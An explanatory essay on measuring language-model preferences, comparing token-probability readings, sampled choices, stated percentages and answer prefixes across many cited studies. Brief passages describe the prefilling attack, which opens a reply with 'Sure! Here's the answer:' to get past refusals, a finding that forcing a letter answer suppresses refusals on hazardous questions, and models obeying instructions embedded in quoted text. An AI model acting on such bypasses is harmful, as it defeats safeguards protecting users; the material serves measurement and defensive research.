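Chat models usually write more than a label, and Sun and Zhang studied answers of this kind. They told GPT-4o that it was in a shop and asked whether it would buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per nappy, while Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. The researchers ran each of the 16 prices 1,000 times at temperature 1. The model replied in its own words, for example "I would choose" followed by a brand name in bold.

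In each reply, Sun and Zhang located the pivot token, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. They then calculated *b*(*j*), the choice probability of each option *j* at that point. The model, rather than the researcher, therefore writes the text before the scored position. Sun and Zhang call this measure "model belief" but take no position on whether models have beliefs. Its value varies between runs because the opening words vary. The pivot came after about six tokens on average, but in some replies the brand appeared much later.

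Averaging *b* over runs gives the same answer as counting choices, even though each reading comes after different words. Once the opening words are fixed, the probability that the run ends in option *j* is exactly *b*(*j*). Averaging over all possible openings therefore gives the overall probability of choosing *j*, and the counts converge on the same value.

The two estimates differ in how much they vary from run to run:

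$$\text{Var}(\text{choice}) = \text{Var}(b) + \mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]$$

The last term is the noise from drawing the final token, and reading the probability removes it. The variation caused by the opening words remains. If the reply always began with the same fixed prefix, *b* would be the same every time, and one reading would be enough. If the model reasoned its way to a decision before naming a brand, *b* would be close to 0 or 1 in every run, and reading it would have almost no advantage over sampling the answer. This is a problem for models that reason before answering.

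In the nappy task, the opening words had little effect. Averaged over the 16 prices, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for model belief, so counting choices takes about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision. With all 1,000 runs, the two methods gave nearly identical curves. The model almost always picked Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and picked them about half the time at 34 cents. Demand mostly fell as the price rose, but it rose unexpectedly at 35 and 40 cents, possibly because of how often round numbers appear in text.

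Sun and Zhang also estimated price sensitivity, the change in the log-odds of buying a brand for each extra cent. Using every sampled choice, they got −0.463. They then checked how close each method came with fewer runs:

| | Model belief | Sampled choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate from 1 run per price | −0.468 | −8.754 |
| Runs per price to be within 10%, with 95% confidence | 5 | 93 |
| Runs per price to be within 5%, with 95% confidence | 16 | 383 |

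The wild estimate from single choices is probably due to a handful of answers often splitting cleanly at one price, which makes the fitted curve almost vertical. When the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5.2, model belief needed about one sixth as many runs as sampled choices, which is still a large reduction, though much smaller than with GPT-4o.

Model belief needs fewer runs than choices to predict well, but it is not more accurate when there are many runs. On three prices left out of the fitting, the typical prediction error from one run per price was 0.062 with model belief and 0.115 with choices. With 100 runs, choices were slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.059 compared with 0.062.

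Two further tests show that the setup affects the results. Requiring a one-word answer made the demand curve steeper, so forcing the reply into a label can change the tendency the researcher is trying to measure. Lowering the temperature made sampled choices overrepresent the more popular brand, while model belief stayed near its usual value. But temperature also affects the opening words, and Sun and Zhang warn that model belief is not guaranteed to be correct at temperatures other than 1.

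### Asking the model for percentages

Asking the model how likely it would be to choose each option takes less computation, but its answer may not match its choices. Sun and Zhang tried this with the same nappies and prices. GPT-4o's stated percentage for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% across the whole price range, although its choices went from almost always Pampers to an even split within a few cents. The model generates a stated percentage as ordinary text, so the figure need not match the probabilities the model would produce if it had to choose.

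Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found the same mismatch on a much larger scale. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the title and abstract of each of 96,800 journal articles from a national assessment of British university research, which awards each article one to four stars. In one condition, they asked for the percentage likelihood of each star rating. In the other, they asked for a single rating and read the probabilities of the alternative digits at the point where the rating appeared.

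The stated percentages barely changed from article to article. The most common reply was 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four, and in the health and life sciences more than half of the replies gave exactly these figures. When the model rated those articles directly, over 90% of the ratings were three stars. Almost every reply gave 10% to one star, a rating the model never gave. But the token probabilities came close to the actual distribution of ratings over repeated runs.

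This study also provides evidence that the probabilities contain useful information beyond the top answer. The model rated one article three stars, with 99.7% on "3", 0.3% on "2" and a trace on "4". Weighting the stars by these probabilities gives 2.997, which separates the article from others with the same rating. Thelwall and Yang compared such weighted scores with the average official rating of each article's department, because the assessors had destroyed the ratings of individual articles. The weighted scores had the highest correlation with these averages in 24 of 34 fields, and those fields contained 98% of the articles. The gain over the usual method of averaging several written ratings was small. Taking only the most probable digit did worse than the usual method, so the improvement came from the probabilities, not the shorter prompt.

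Some researchers prefer stated percentages because they can differ from the model's sampled answers, but that difference makes them unsuitable here. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 American airports to choose from. Of 300 single answers at temperature 1, 97% named Chicago O'Hare and the rest Chicago Midway. When they asked for a full list of probabilities, the model spread them over about 34 airports. The researchers concluded that sampling single answers misses the structure of the distribution.

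A spread over 34 airports simulates a population of travellers more plausibly than sending everyone to Chicago does, but when the model picks one airport, it picks O'Hare 97% of the time. The stated list may describe how the model represents travellers in general, and Huang and colleagues regard the two methods as capturing different information.

### The case for sampling

The strongest practical argument for sampling is that it works with any model that can reply, including those whose interfaces hide the probabilities. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had GPT-6 Luna play students with various tastes and choose between two tutors' answers. They avoided token probabilities for a different reason, which is that post-training may spoil a chat model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often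 it is right.

Their alternative was to sample four one-letter answers for each prompt. If $n_A$ of the four are A, the estimated log-odds are

$$\ln \frac{n_A + \tfrac12}{4 - n_A + \tfrac12}$$

Adding one half to each count prevents infinite log-odds when all four answers agree. With four answers, a prompt can produce only five estimates, equivalent to probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All four answers agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts, depending on the set of students, and each of those prompts received the most extreme log-odds possible, ln 9 or −ln 9. True probabilities of 0.93 and 0.9999 would usually both be estimated as 0.9. Weaker preferences can also produce that estimate, since an option with a probability of 0.75 is chosen in all four answers 32% of the time.

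Puech and colleagues varied the order and labels of the answers, so each comparison had four prompts and 16 samples. In 38% to 41% of comparisons, all 16 samples still favoured the same answer. This had little effect on the ranking of the tutors' answers. When the researchers split each prompt's samples in half, the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, with an estimated reliability of 0.99 for the full set. A few samples are enough to find out which options a model favours, but they make strong preferences look more similar in strength than they are.

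Sampling doesn't solve the calibration problem, though. Every sampled reply in the study was a valid single letter, so sampling at temperature 1 draws from the same distribution whose calibration was in doubt. If post-training has raised an option's probability from 0.8 to 0.98, the model will also choose that option in 98% of samples.

Whether miscalibration matters depends on what the probability is supposed to predict. It matters for Puech and colleagues because their simulated student stands in for a human one, whereas a question about the model's own preference has no such external standard. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons themselves. They chose the model's favourite 85% of the time where its estimate was at the maximum of 0.9, but only 66% of the time where its estimate averaged 0.80. The cap at 0.9 may have helped by accident, since higher estimates would have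 been further from the human choices.

In the same study, the researchers repeated the judging with TypeSafe Jev, a specialised model that outputs a probability for each answer, and averaged its log-odds directly. It agreed with the human choices 73.5% of the time, as often as GPT-6 Luna did. Because the models were different, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, but it gives no sign that sampling was better.

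### Readings that change between runs

A probability reading has no sampling error, but two identical requests can still return different probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts repeatedly on four models small enough for a single graphics card. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. These shifts occur because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order depends on what else the card is processing.

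The softmax explains part of this pattern. If rounding changes the log-odds by a small amount *δ*, a probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 0.25*δ* at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01*δ* at $p = 0.99$. The log-odds may therefore be just as unsteady for strong preferences as for weak ones, even though the probabilities for strong preferences look stable.

Commercial services add other sources of variation, such as sending successive requests to different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the log-probabilities fluctuate around an average. Such shifts can be large enough to matter for a preference study. In one example from Thelwall and Yang, four runs on the same article all produced "Score: 3*", but the probability of the 3 was 82% in two runs and 92% in the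 other two. The presence of only two distinct values suggests different machines or settings rather than random rounding, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

Even an imprecise probability reading is more informative than one sampled answer. If the true average is 87% and each reading misses it by 5 points, a researcher would need about 45 sampled answers to match that precision. Averaging several readings, preferably spread over time, reduces the error further.

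Averaging only makes sense if the model stays the same, and providers sometimes change it without notice. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and detected likely changes at several providers, including nine across the 14 endpoints of the hosting company Fireworks. Their test compares average log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. In experiments on open-weight models, ten one-token replies from each version were enough to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. A preference study that runs for weeks could include the same check with few extra requests.

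### Does a higher probability mean a stronger preference?

The probability measures how consistently a model would choose an option, which can differ from how strongly the model prefers it. Suppose a model picks £10 over £9 with a probability of 0.999, and the report over the poem with a probability of 0.75. The first choice is more consistent because the comparison is easy, even though only £1 is at stake.

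Economists and psychologists connect the two ideas with a model of noisy choice, which Puech and colleagues also use. Each option has a utility *u*, and the probability of choosing A is

$$\Pr(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The log-odds are then $\beta(u_A - u_B)$, the difference in utility multiplied by a factor *β* that describes how reliably the model chooses the option with higher utility. If this formula holds, log-odds of 2 mean twice the difference in utility that log-odds of 1 do. But choices alone can't separate *β* from the utilities, because doubling *β* has the same effect as doubling every difference. Comparing log-odds within one model under one fixed format is therefore more defensible than comparing them across models. A model with a probability of 0.99 may have the same utilities as a model with 0.75, but a larger *β*.

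Post-training is one reason to expect *β* to differ between models. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good replies and applies a penalty, of strength *λ*, for moving away from the starting model. If training reached its ideal end point with one-letter replies, the log-odds would be

$$\ell_{\text{after}} = \ell_{\text{before}} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\lambda}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers. Halving the penalty would double the contribution of the rewards, so a technical setting of the training run would make the same difference in reward look like a stronger preference.

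Training can also make a token highly probable even when a different token would barely change the result. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied the opening words of replies to maths problems, such as "First" or "Let". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most probable opener had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most probable had 0.000013. The model still solved 85% of the problems when forced to start with the twentieth, compared with 88% for the most probable one.

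Kim and No trace part of this to how training assigns credit. When a reply earns a reward, training reinforces all of its tokens, including the opener. The most common opener appears in the largest number of successful replies, so its probability keeps rising, which they observed during training. They also compared two versions of Gemma 4 31B. The base model spread its probability over several openers and succeeded less often with the less probable ones. The post-trained version put nearly all of its probability on one opener, although its success rate was almost the same with the others.

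The result for openers shows that a very high first-token probability can develop without a matching difference in how good the alternatives are. It doesn't show that the probabilities of A and B are equally uninformative, because an option label is itself the answer, so the reward in training can depend directly on it. Post-training may also have created the preference being measured, as in Nguyen's coin-flip experiment, so not all of its effects are distortions. A sharpened probability still accurately measures the model's tendency to choose an option, but its distance from 0.5 depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

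We can measure the strength of a preference independently of *β* by finding how much the model gives up for an option. In Sun and Zhang's task, the model was about equally likely to choose Pampers at 34 cents or Huggies at 30, so its preference for Pampers was equivalent to about 4 cents per nappy. Doubling all the log-odds would make the demand curve steeper on both sides of that price, but it wouldn't move the even split, where the log-odds are zero. Bianco and Shiller's game, which sets points against descriptions of pain and pleasure, allows the same kind of comparison.

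## Does the reading match what the model writes, and does the prefix help?

A choice probability describes one position in the text, where the model is about to write A or B. A user sees the whole reply, which may open with a pleasantry, argue both sides or decline to choose. In 2024, researchers found that chat models often gave one option the highest first-token probability but chose another in their written replies. This mismatch is one reason researchers began to add answer prefixes. The models they tested are several generations old, and newer ones follow format instructions better.

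### The mismatch found in 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer, generated with greedy decoding. They asked six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions about public issues, taken from the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and presented each question's options in ten different orders. To identify the option chosen in each written answer, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it matched the human labels 99% of the time.

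The most probable letter and the written answer differed on 66% of questions for Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in its family, and on 13% for the 70B version. Refusals caused part of the gap. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to 51% of the questions, often when its most probable letter still stood for an opinion. But the two also differed in many replies that chose an option.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Showing them an example of the format helped much less. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was C on about 85% of questions, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. An opinion question has no correct answer to demonstrate, so any letter in the example acts as a hint, which is a good reason to vary the letter, as *Representational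 Equality* did in its "What is 1+1?" examples.

In a companion paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which of the two answers is more stable. They gave four chat models the MMLU exam and altered the questions with typos, swapped words and reordered options. The written and first-token answers differed on 10% of questions for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 7B. For models whose two answers differed often, the written answers were more stable and more accurate. Gemma 7B scored 51% by its written answers and 30% by its first tokens. For Mistral 7B, it made almost no difference which answer the researchers used.

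Refusals can make written answers look more stable than they are. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in the exam's section on moral scenarios, whatever the order of the options, so its written answers there showed no position effect. Gemma 7B provides better evidence for written answers because it rarely replied with anything outside the listed options.

### Two ways the first token misleads

In the first kind of failure, the most probable token isn't one of the answer options. Gemma 7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving a letter, so the letter was its third token. Wang and colleagues tried reading the probabilities at that position instead, which made the readings slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply, are a current example. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) excluded them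 from its first-token tests, explaining for Qwen3 30B that a trained opening such as "Okay" always comes first.

The second kind is the misreading from the "A poem, please" example, where the most probable token is an option letter used as an ordinary word. This is harder to notice because the option mass may be high when the reply is about to begin with the article "A", so the reading looks like a clear choice of option A. If "Okay" takes most of the probability instead, the option mass is low, and a researcher who recorded it can see that something is wrong.

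### Newer models

The first failure is now uncommon in large chat models that receive a clear instruction and don't reason before answering. For example, all five models that Wasson and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on the two labels. Such a model nearly always writes a bare label, which leaves little room for a mismatch between its reply and its probabilities.

Telling the model what format to answer in makes the next-token reading match its written answer more closely. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Four people read 1,000 replies to exam questions and noted which option each reply gave. The researchers compared these notes with the most probable label after "Answer:", using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement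 no better than chance. Kappa was 0.75 when the models could reply in any format and 0.94 when the prompt required a fixed one. Agreement among the human readers was 0.985.

A format rule can raise agreement between the label reading and the written reply by changing what the model writes. Molfese and colleagues give the example of a question about what a desert environment is like. When the model replies freely, it discusses low rainfall and chooses the correct answer, C, "arid and parched", while the label reading gives A. Under the fixed format, it replies "Answer: D", and every method of reading the answer gives D, so the reading matches the reply but both are wrong.

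Recent studies of written answers suggest that the answer format matters more when no answer is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free text with multiple choice on preference questions that the available information didn't settle. The results differed significantly in 10 of 20 comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 11 of 20 for Gemini 2.5. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) used preference tasks with one correct solution, and there Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well overall whether it wrote the solution or picked it from a list. Having a correct answer doesn't always remove the difference, though. *PairPref* found a gap between picking a suitable reply and writing one, in tests that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. None of these comparisons used token probabilities, but they show that current models can give different results when they choose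 from a list than when they write freely.

### What a prefix repairs

A prefix addresses both first-token failures by supplying the opening words of the model's reply. Safety researchers knew this technique as the prefilling attack, in which someone starts the reply with words like "Sure! Here's the answer:" so that the model goes on to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues used it as a measurement tool.

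They tested eight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on thirteen multiple-choice benchmarks. Their standard prefix was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They measured each model's validity rate, which is the share of questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. They also considered only the option letters and checked whether the most probable one was correct. The table shows four of their results.

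| Model and benchmark | Validity rate without prefix | With prefix | Letter accuracy without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Phi-4 14B, MMLU | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Ministral 8B, Social IQa | 94.3% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 75.9% |

The first two rows show that a low validity rate can be nearly harmless or very harmful. Llama 3.1 8B rarely began its answer with a letter, yet its most probable letter was usually correct without the prefix. Gemma 2 9B always began with "The", and choosing its most probable letter was not much better than guessing. A researcher who looks only at the letters' probabilities would see ordinary-looking choice probabilities in both cases.

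The prefix didn't always make a letter the most probable token. With Phi-4 on MMLU, another token was still the most probable on nearly 60% of questions. With Ministral on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, a letter was the most probable token less often with the prefix than without it. In both cases, comparing only the letters' probabilities was slightly more accurate with the prefix, so the prefix can improve the ranking of the options without reliably making a letter the most probable token.

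Cappelletti and colleagues tested for the second failure by counting the different tokens that followed a valid letter. Only a few tokens, such as a full stop or the end of the reply, are likely to follow a letter used as a label, whereas the word "A" can come before almost any noun. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU work out to roughly 40 different next tokens without the prefix and about 5 with it, so the letter was much more likely to be an answer when the prefix was used.

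The prefix raised every model's average letter accuracy across the benchmarks, by between 1.9 and 27.2 percentage points, but it lowered some individual results. Gemma 7B dropped from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a benchmark about moral decisions. The wording of the prefix was partly responsible, since the model averaged 70.4% across ten prefixes that ranged from "I choose:" to a long sentence about the question's context and underlying assumptions. The standard deviation between wordings was under 1 percentage point for every model on MMLU, but between 3 and 9 points on Moral Stories. A preference study should therefore check several prefixes, because stable results on factual questions don't guarantee stable results on other kinds.

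### How close is the prefixed reading to a free reply?

Cappelletti and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words and had GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 70B classify the replies. Accuracy with the prefix was usually close to that of these free replies and sometimes higher. For Phi-4 on OpenBookQA, a science test, the prefix reduced the difference in accuracy from 7.6 percentage points to 1.6. Free replies were noticeably more accurate on MathQA, where the models benefited from working through the problem before answering.

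This comparison shows that the two methods score similarly, but it doesn't show how often they give the same answer. If both are right on 80% of questions, they could still disagree on 40%, since each could be right on the 20% that the other gets wrong. They probably disagree much less than that, because some questions are harder than others for any method. But preference questions have no correct answers, so a preference study can't compare accuracy and needs to know how often the methods agree on each question. Wang and colleagues measured this in *My Answer is C*, but the prefix experiments did not.

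Most of the benchmarks also use questions with a correct answer, which preference questions lack. A model that has learned that Rome is the capital of Italy should choose Rome after nearly any opening, so fixing the opening changes little. This explanation fits Kim and No's experiment with forced openings on maths problems, in which post-trained models did almost as well after unusual openings as after their usual ones. But on a question about poems and reports, one opening may lead to a reply about being useful and another to a reply about having fun, and each may favour a different option.

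### Tests on opinion questions

The evidence for the prefix is weaker for questions about attitudes. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models to predict how individual people had answered political surveys. Each prompt described a person's age, politics and other characteristics. The researchers compared eight ways of obtaining the answer, including first-token probabilities, the prefix "My answer is", and a free reply that the same model then classified.

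They scored the predictions with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and here weights each answer option equally. Compared with the first-token reading, the prefix raised the score by 0.07 for votes in the 2017 German election and lowered it by 0.02 on American questions about social change. The difference was not statistically significant for votes in the 2016 American and 2025 German elections. Classifying free replies scored higher than the first-token reading on all four surveys, by 0.04 to 0.22.

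The prefix also did little to make the answers more consistent. The researchers presented the options in four ways, with letters or full text and in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the results agreed, with 1 being perfect agreement. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.32 with the prefix, and 0.76 when the models replied freely and their replies were then classified.

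These results count against this particular prefix more than against fixed openings in general. Another of the eight methods forced the reply into a fixed format with a field called "answer_option" and allowed only the listed options as its value. This method also takes a choice from next-token probabilities after a fixed opening. Its agreement score was 0.74, and it predicted individual answers better than any other method on the three election surveys. One possible reason is that the prompt told the model to use this format, so the model was already likely to write that opening. The prompt didn't ask for "My answer is", which can also lead naturally to "that" or to an explanation. The methods differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that this is the reason.

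The researchers judged every method against human answers. That is the right standard for simulating voters but not for measuring a model's own preferences, because a prefixed reading could describe the model's tendency perfectly and still predict badly how a person votes.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models to choose the answers that best matched their own beliefs. They used 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and three prompt styles: a plain question, the same question with the prefix "Certainly! I would select option", and a version with a worked example. Changing the style often changed the chosen option, whether the researchers read the probability of each option's letter, scored the full text of each answer or sampled ten written replies. Larger models' choices changed less.

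Shen and colleagues found that written replies had no consistent advantage over letter probabilities when the prompt style changed, in contrast to the exam results in *Look at the Text*. Scoring the full text of each answer was the most stable method on average. Because they averaged over all pairs of prompt styles, their results don't isolate the effect of the prefix, but they do show that written replies are not a fixed standard. If a model's written choice changes with the prompt, a reading that disagrees with it under one prompt may agree with it under another.

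Neither study compared, question by question, the probabilities read after a prefix with the choices the model writes freely. To test this directly, researchers could take a few hundred preference pairs, read the probabilities after the prefix, and sample many replies to the same questions without it. Raters who couldn't see the probabilities would mark each reply as A, B or no choice. This would show how often the two methods favour the same option, and how often the prefix produces a choice that the model would not normally make.

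### One opening or all of them

There is a reason to expect some disagreement even if both measurements work perfectly, because they measure different quantities. In ordinary use the model may open its reply in many ways, and each opening affects what it goes on to choose. If *o* stands for an opening, the probability that the reply chooses A is

$$P(A) = \sum_o P(o)\,P(A \mid o)$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability of the opening and $P(A \mid o)$ is the probability of choosing A after it. This is the average that Sun and Zhang estimated when they read the probability of a brand inside many different replies. A researcher who adds a prefix reads $P(A \mid o)$ for a single opening, and this opening may be one the model almost never writes.

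Suppose a model usually says that it has no preference between (A) summarising a report and (B) writing a poem. The table gives invented probabilities for four kinds of opening. The row for "I prefer option (" uses the probabilities from the earlier worked example.

| Opening | Probability of opening | Then chooses report | Then chooses poem | Makes no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have preferences" | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
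| "Both sound worthwhile" | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "I'd go with" | 0.099 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "I prefer option (" | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| All replies together | 1.000 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

When a user asks this question, the model makes no choice in 74% of replies. When it does choose, it picks the report 46% of the time, so it leans slightly towards the poem. After the prefix, the report has a choice probability of 75%. The prefix makes the model appear to have a clear preference when it usually doesn't choose, and it reverses the direction of that preference. The option mass after the prefix is 0.96, so checking it would not reveal either problem.

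Bayes' rule shows when this reversal can happen. The odds after an opening are

$$\frac{P(A \mid o)}{P(B \mid o)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)}$$

Here $P(o \mid A)$ is the share of replies choosing A that begin with the opening *o*. In the example, "I prefer option (" begins 0.60% of the replies that choose the report and 0.17% of those that choose the poem, a ratio of about 3.5. Multiplying the ordinary odds of 0.86 by this ratio gives the 3 to 1 odds that the researcher reads. The prefix leaves the odds unchanged only if replies choosing one option are as likely to begin with it as replies choosing the other.

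A prefix that the model rarely writes is therefore not necessarily misleading. The model might rarely write "I prefer option (" only because it usually puts the letter in bold instead of in brackets, and this habit could affect both options equally. A prefix that expresses an attitude is riskier. "Certainly! I would select option" starts a reply by an assistant that is happy to give an opinion, and such replies may favour different options from cautious ones. A prefix like "The most useful choice is" would favour the report, because it changes the question from which option the model prefers to which is most useful. The model may also react to the prefix as text it didn't write, which *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates.

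Researchers can measure how unusual a prefix is by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as they would to score a full answer. They can also include an instruction in the question to begin the reply with the prefix. If the model complies, the prefix becomes highly probable and the two quantities are nearly equal. This doesn't recover the answer the model would ordinarily give, because the instruction changes the question, but it does put the requirement to choose in the prompt, where readers can see it.

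The appropriate quantity depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know what users will hear when they ask a chatbot for its opinion needs the ordinary probabilities, including the 74% of replies that make no choice. The 46% figure describes only what the model picks when it makes a choice. The model may make choices on very different occasions for different pairs of activities, so comparing such figures across pairs can be misleading.

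The prefixed reading shows which option the model favours when its reply must state a choice in a particular form. This suits work like that of Sofroniew and colleagues, who needed comparable scores for thousands of pairs and could not have built their ranking from replies without a choice. It may also suit a model working inside software that accepts only a completed form, where a fixed opening is normal. Researchers should describe the result as a choice under that format, without claiming that the model would volunteer it.

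### Refusals behind the prefix

The missing 74% matters most when the model has been avoiding the choice for a reason. A prefix suppresses refusals because it puts the model past the point where it would usually decline, which made prefixes useful as an attack. Even an instruction to answer with a letter can have this effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models answered hazardous questions in multiple-choice form that they refused when the questions were open-ended. In a preference study, researchers would still get a choice probability for two activities that the model would refuse to carry out, and they couldn't tell from that number whether the model would accept or refuse them.

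Current models still decline some opinion questions. When *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) asked directly for views on 38 topics, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 30% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8%. When the simulated user argued for a position instead of asking for the model's view, refusals fell to 1% or less for every model. Researchers therefore need to measure the refusal rate on their own questions instead of relying on a rate from another study.

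Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals. Shen and colleagues divided each reply without a valid option equally among the options, so a model that refused every time would look indifferent. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which tests whether assistants mirror their users' politics, treats refusals as missing answers in its main analysis. It also tries scoring each refusal as 5, the midpoint of its scale, but warns that a system that refuses 80% of users and agrees with the rest would then look almost like one that mirrors nobody. The same problem applies to measuring preferences, because log-odds of zero should mean that the model chose both options equally often, and a refusal is not evidence of that.

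Token probabilities can help to detect refusals if the researcher reads them before adding the prefix. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) used the log-probabilities of the first token to predict the type of reply before the model wrote it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored the opening "I can't" in Llama 3.2 3B by adding the log-probabilities of its three tokens, combining the versions with straight and curly apostrophes. About 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled replies began this way, but in a comparison of one refused and one answered prompt, the refused one had the higher score only about 76% of the time. A score for one phrase will also miss polite refusals and replies that say both options have merits.

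Researchers can detect these cases by sampling replies without the prefix, which is practical for a subset of a study's questions. In the poem example, 74% of replies make no choice, and a sample of 100 would estimate that share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The researcher could then state that the model usually makes no choice and that the report's choice probability after the prefix is 75%.

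## How can one check that the model is answering the question being scored?

As well as a refusal, a prefix or a choice probability can hide that the model is about to answer a different question in the prompt. If A had a probability of 3 in a trillion and B had 1 in a trillion, renormalising would still give A a choice probability of 0.75, as in the worked example.

### A forecast that starts with the wrong answer

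*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a prompt with this problem. One model writes a short note about a passage, and a reader model uses only the note to answer a multiple-choice question on the passage. A forecasting model then sees the note and the question, and estimates how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The forecasting prompt quotes the whole question, including its last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast comes after that line.

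In one example, the note gives away the correct answer, A. Qwen3 4B put almost all of its probability on the token A, and about 5 in a trillion on the five permitted numbers combined. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "A" and then its forecast, "50", on the next line, after the position where they had read the probabilities.

The model wasn't just copying the letter from the note. An answer letter was still the most probable token in 58 of 60 other prompts where the note was about an unrelated passage.

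Guo and colleagues then measured the option mass of the five numbers on 64 questions, with and without the prefix "Out of 100 such readers, about". The table shows the median for each of nine models.

| Model | Option mass without prefix | With prefix | Usual first token without prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 0.999 | Answer letter |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 in 10¹⁴ | 0.9995 | Answer letter |
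| Qwen3 14B | 1 in 10⁸ | 0.99999 | Answer letter |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.004 | 0.999 | Answer letter or "Answer" |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.0006 | 0.93 | Answer letter |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.39 | 0.89 | Answer letter |
| Mistral 7B | 3 in 10⁶ | 0.99 | Space or answer letter |
| Falcon 7B | 0.0001 | 0.53 | Space or line break |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0003 | 0.99 | "A", as in "A clever question!" |

The prefix raised every median from below one half to above it. Even with the prefix, though, Mistral's option mass was below one half on 7 of the 64 questions, and on one of them it was 0.002. In the Llama row, "A" is again an ordinary word, and we can tell this from the low option mass only because the permitted answers are numbers.

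### Tracing the cause

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers deleted the sentence "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." from the quoted question. The four Qwen3 models no longer started with an answer letter, and their median option mass rose above 0.9. When the researchers kept the sentence but deleted the four lettered choices, an answer letter was still the most probable token on 67% to 89% of questions for the three smaller Qwen3 models. The quoted instruction was therefore the main reason these models started with a letter. Without that instruction, Phi-3 still started with a letter on half the questions, and it stopped only when the choices were deleted too.

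The researchers also replaced the sentence with other instructions, such as "Translate the passage into French." Six of the seven models they tested translated something in 22% to 97% of their replies. An instruction to summarise had much less effect, and no model followed it in more than 19% of replies.

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same confusion in written output. They asked models to translate, proofread or rewrite texts that looked like instructions, and the models often followed the instructions in the text instead of the request, even when the prompt explicitly separated the two.

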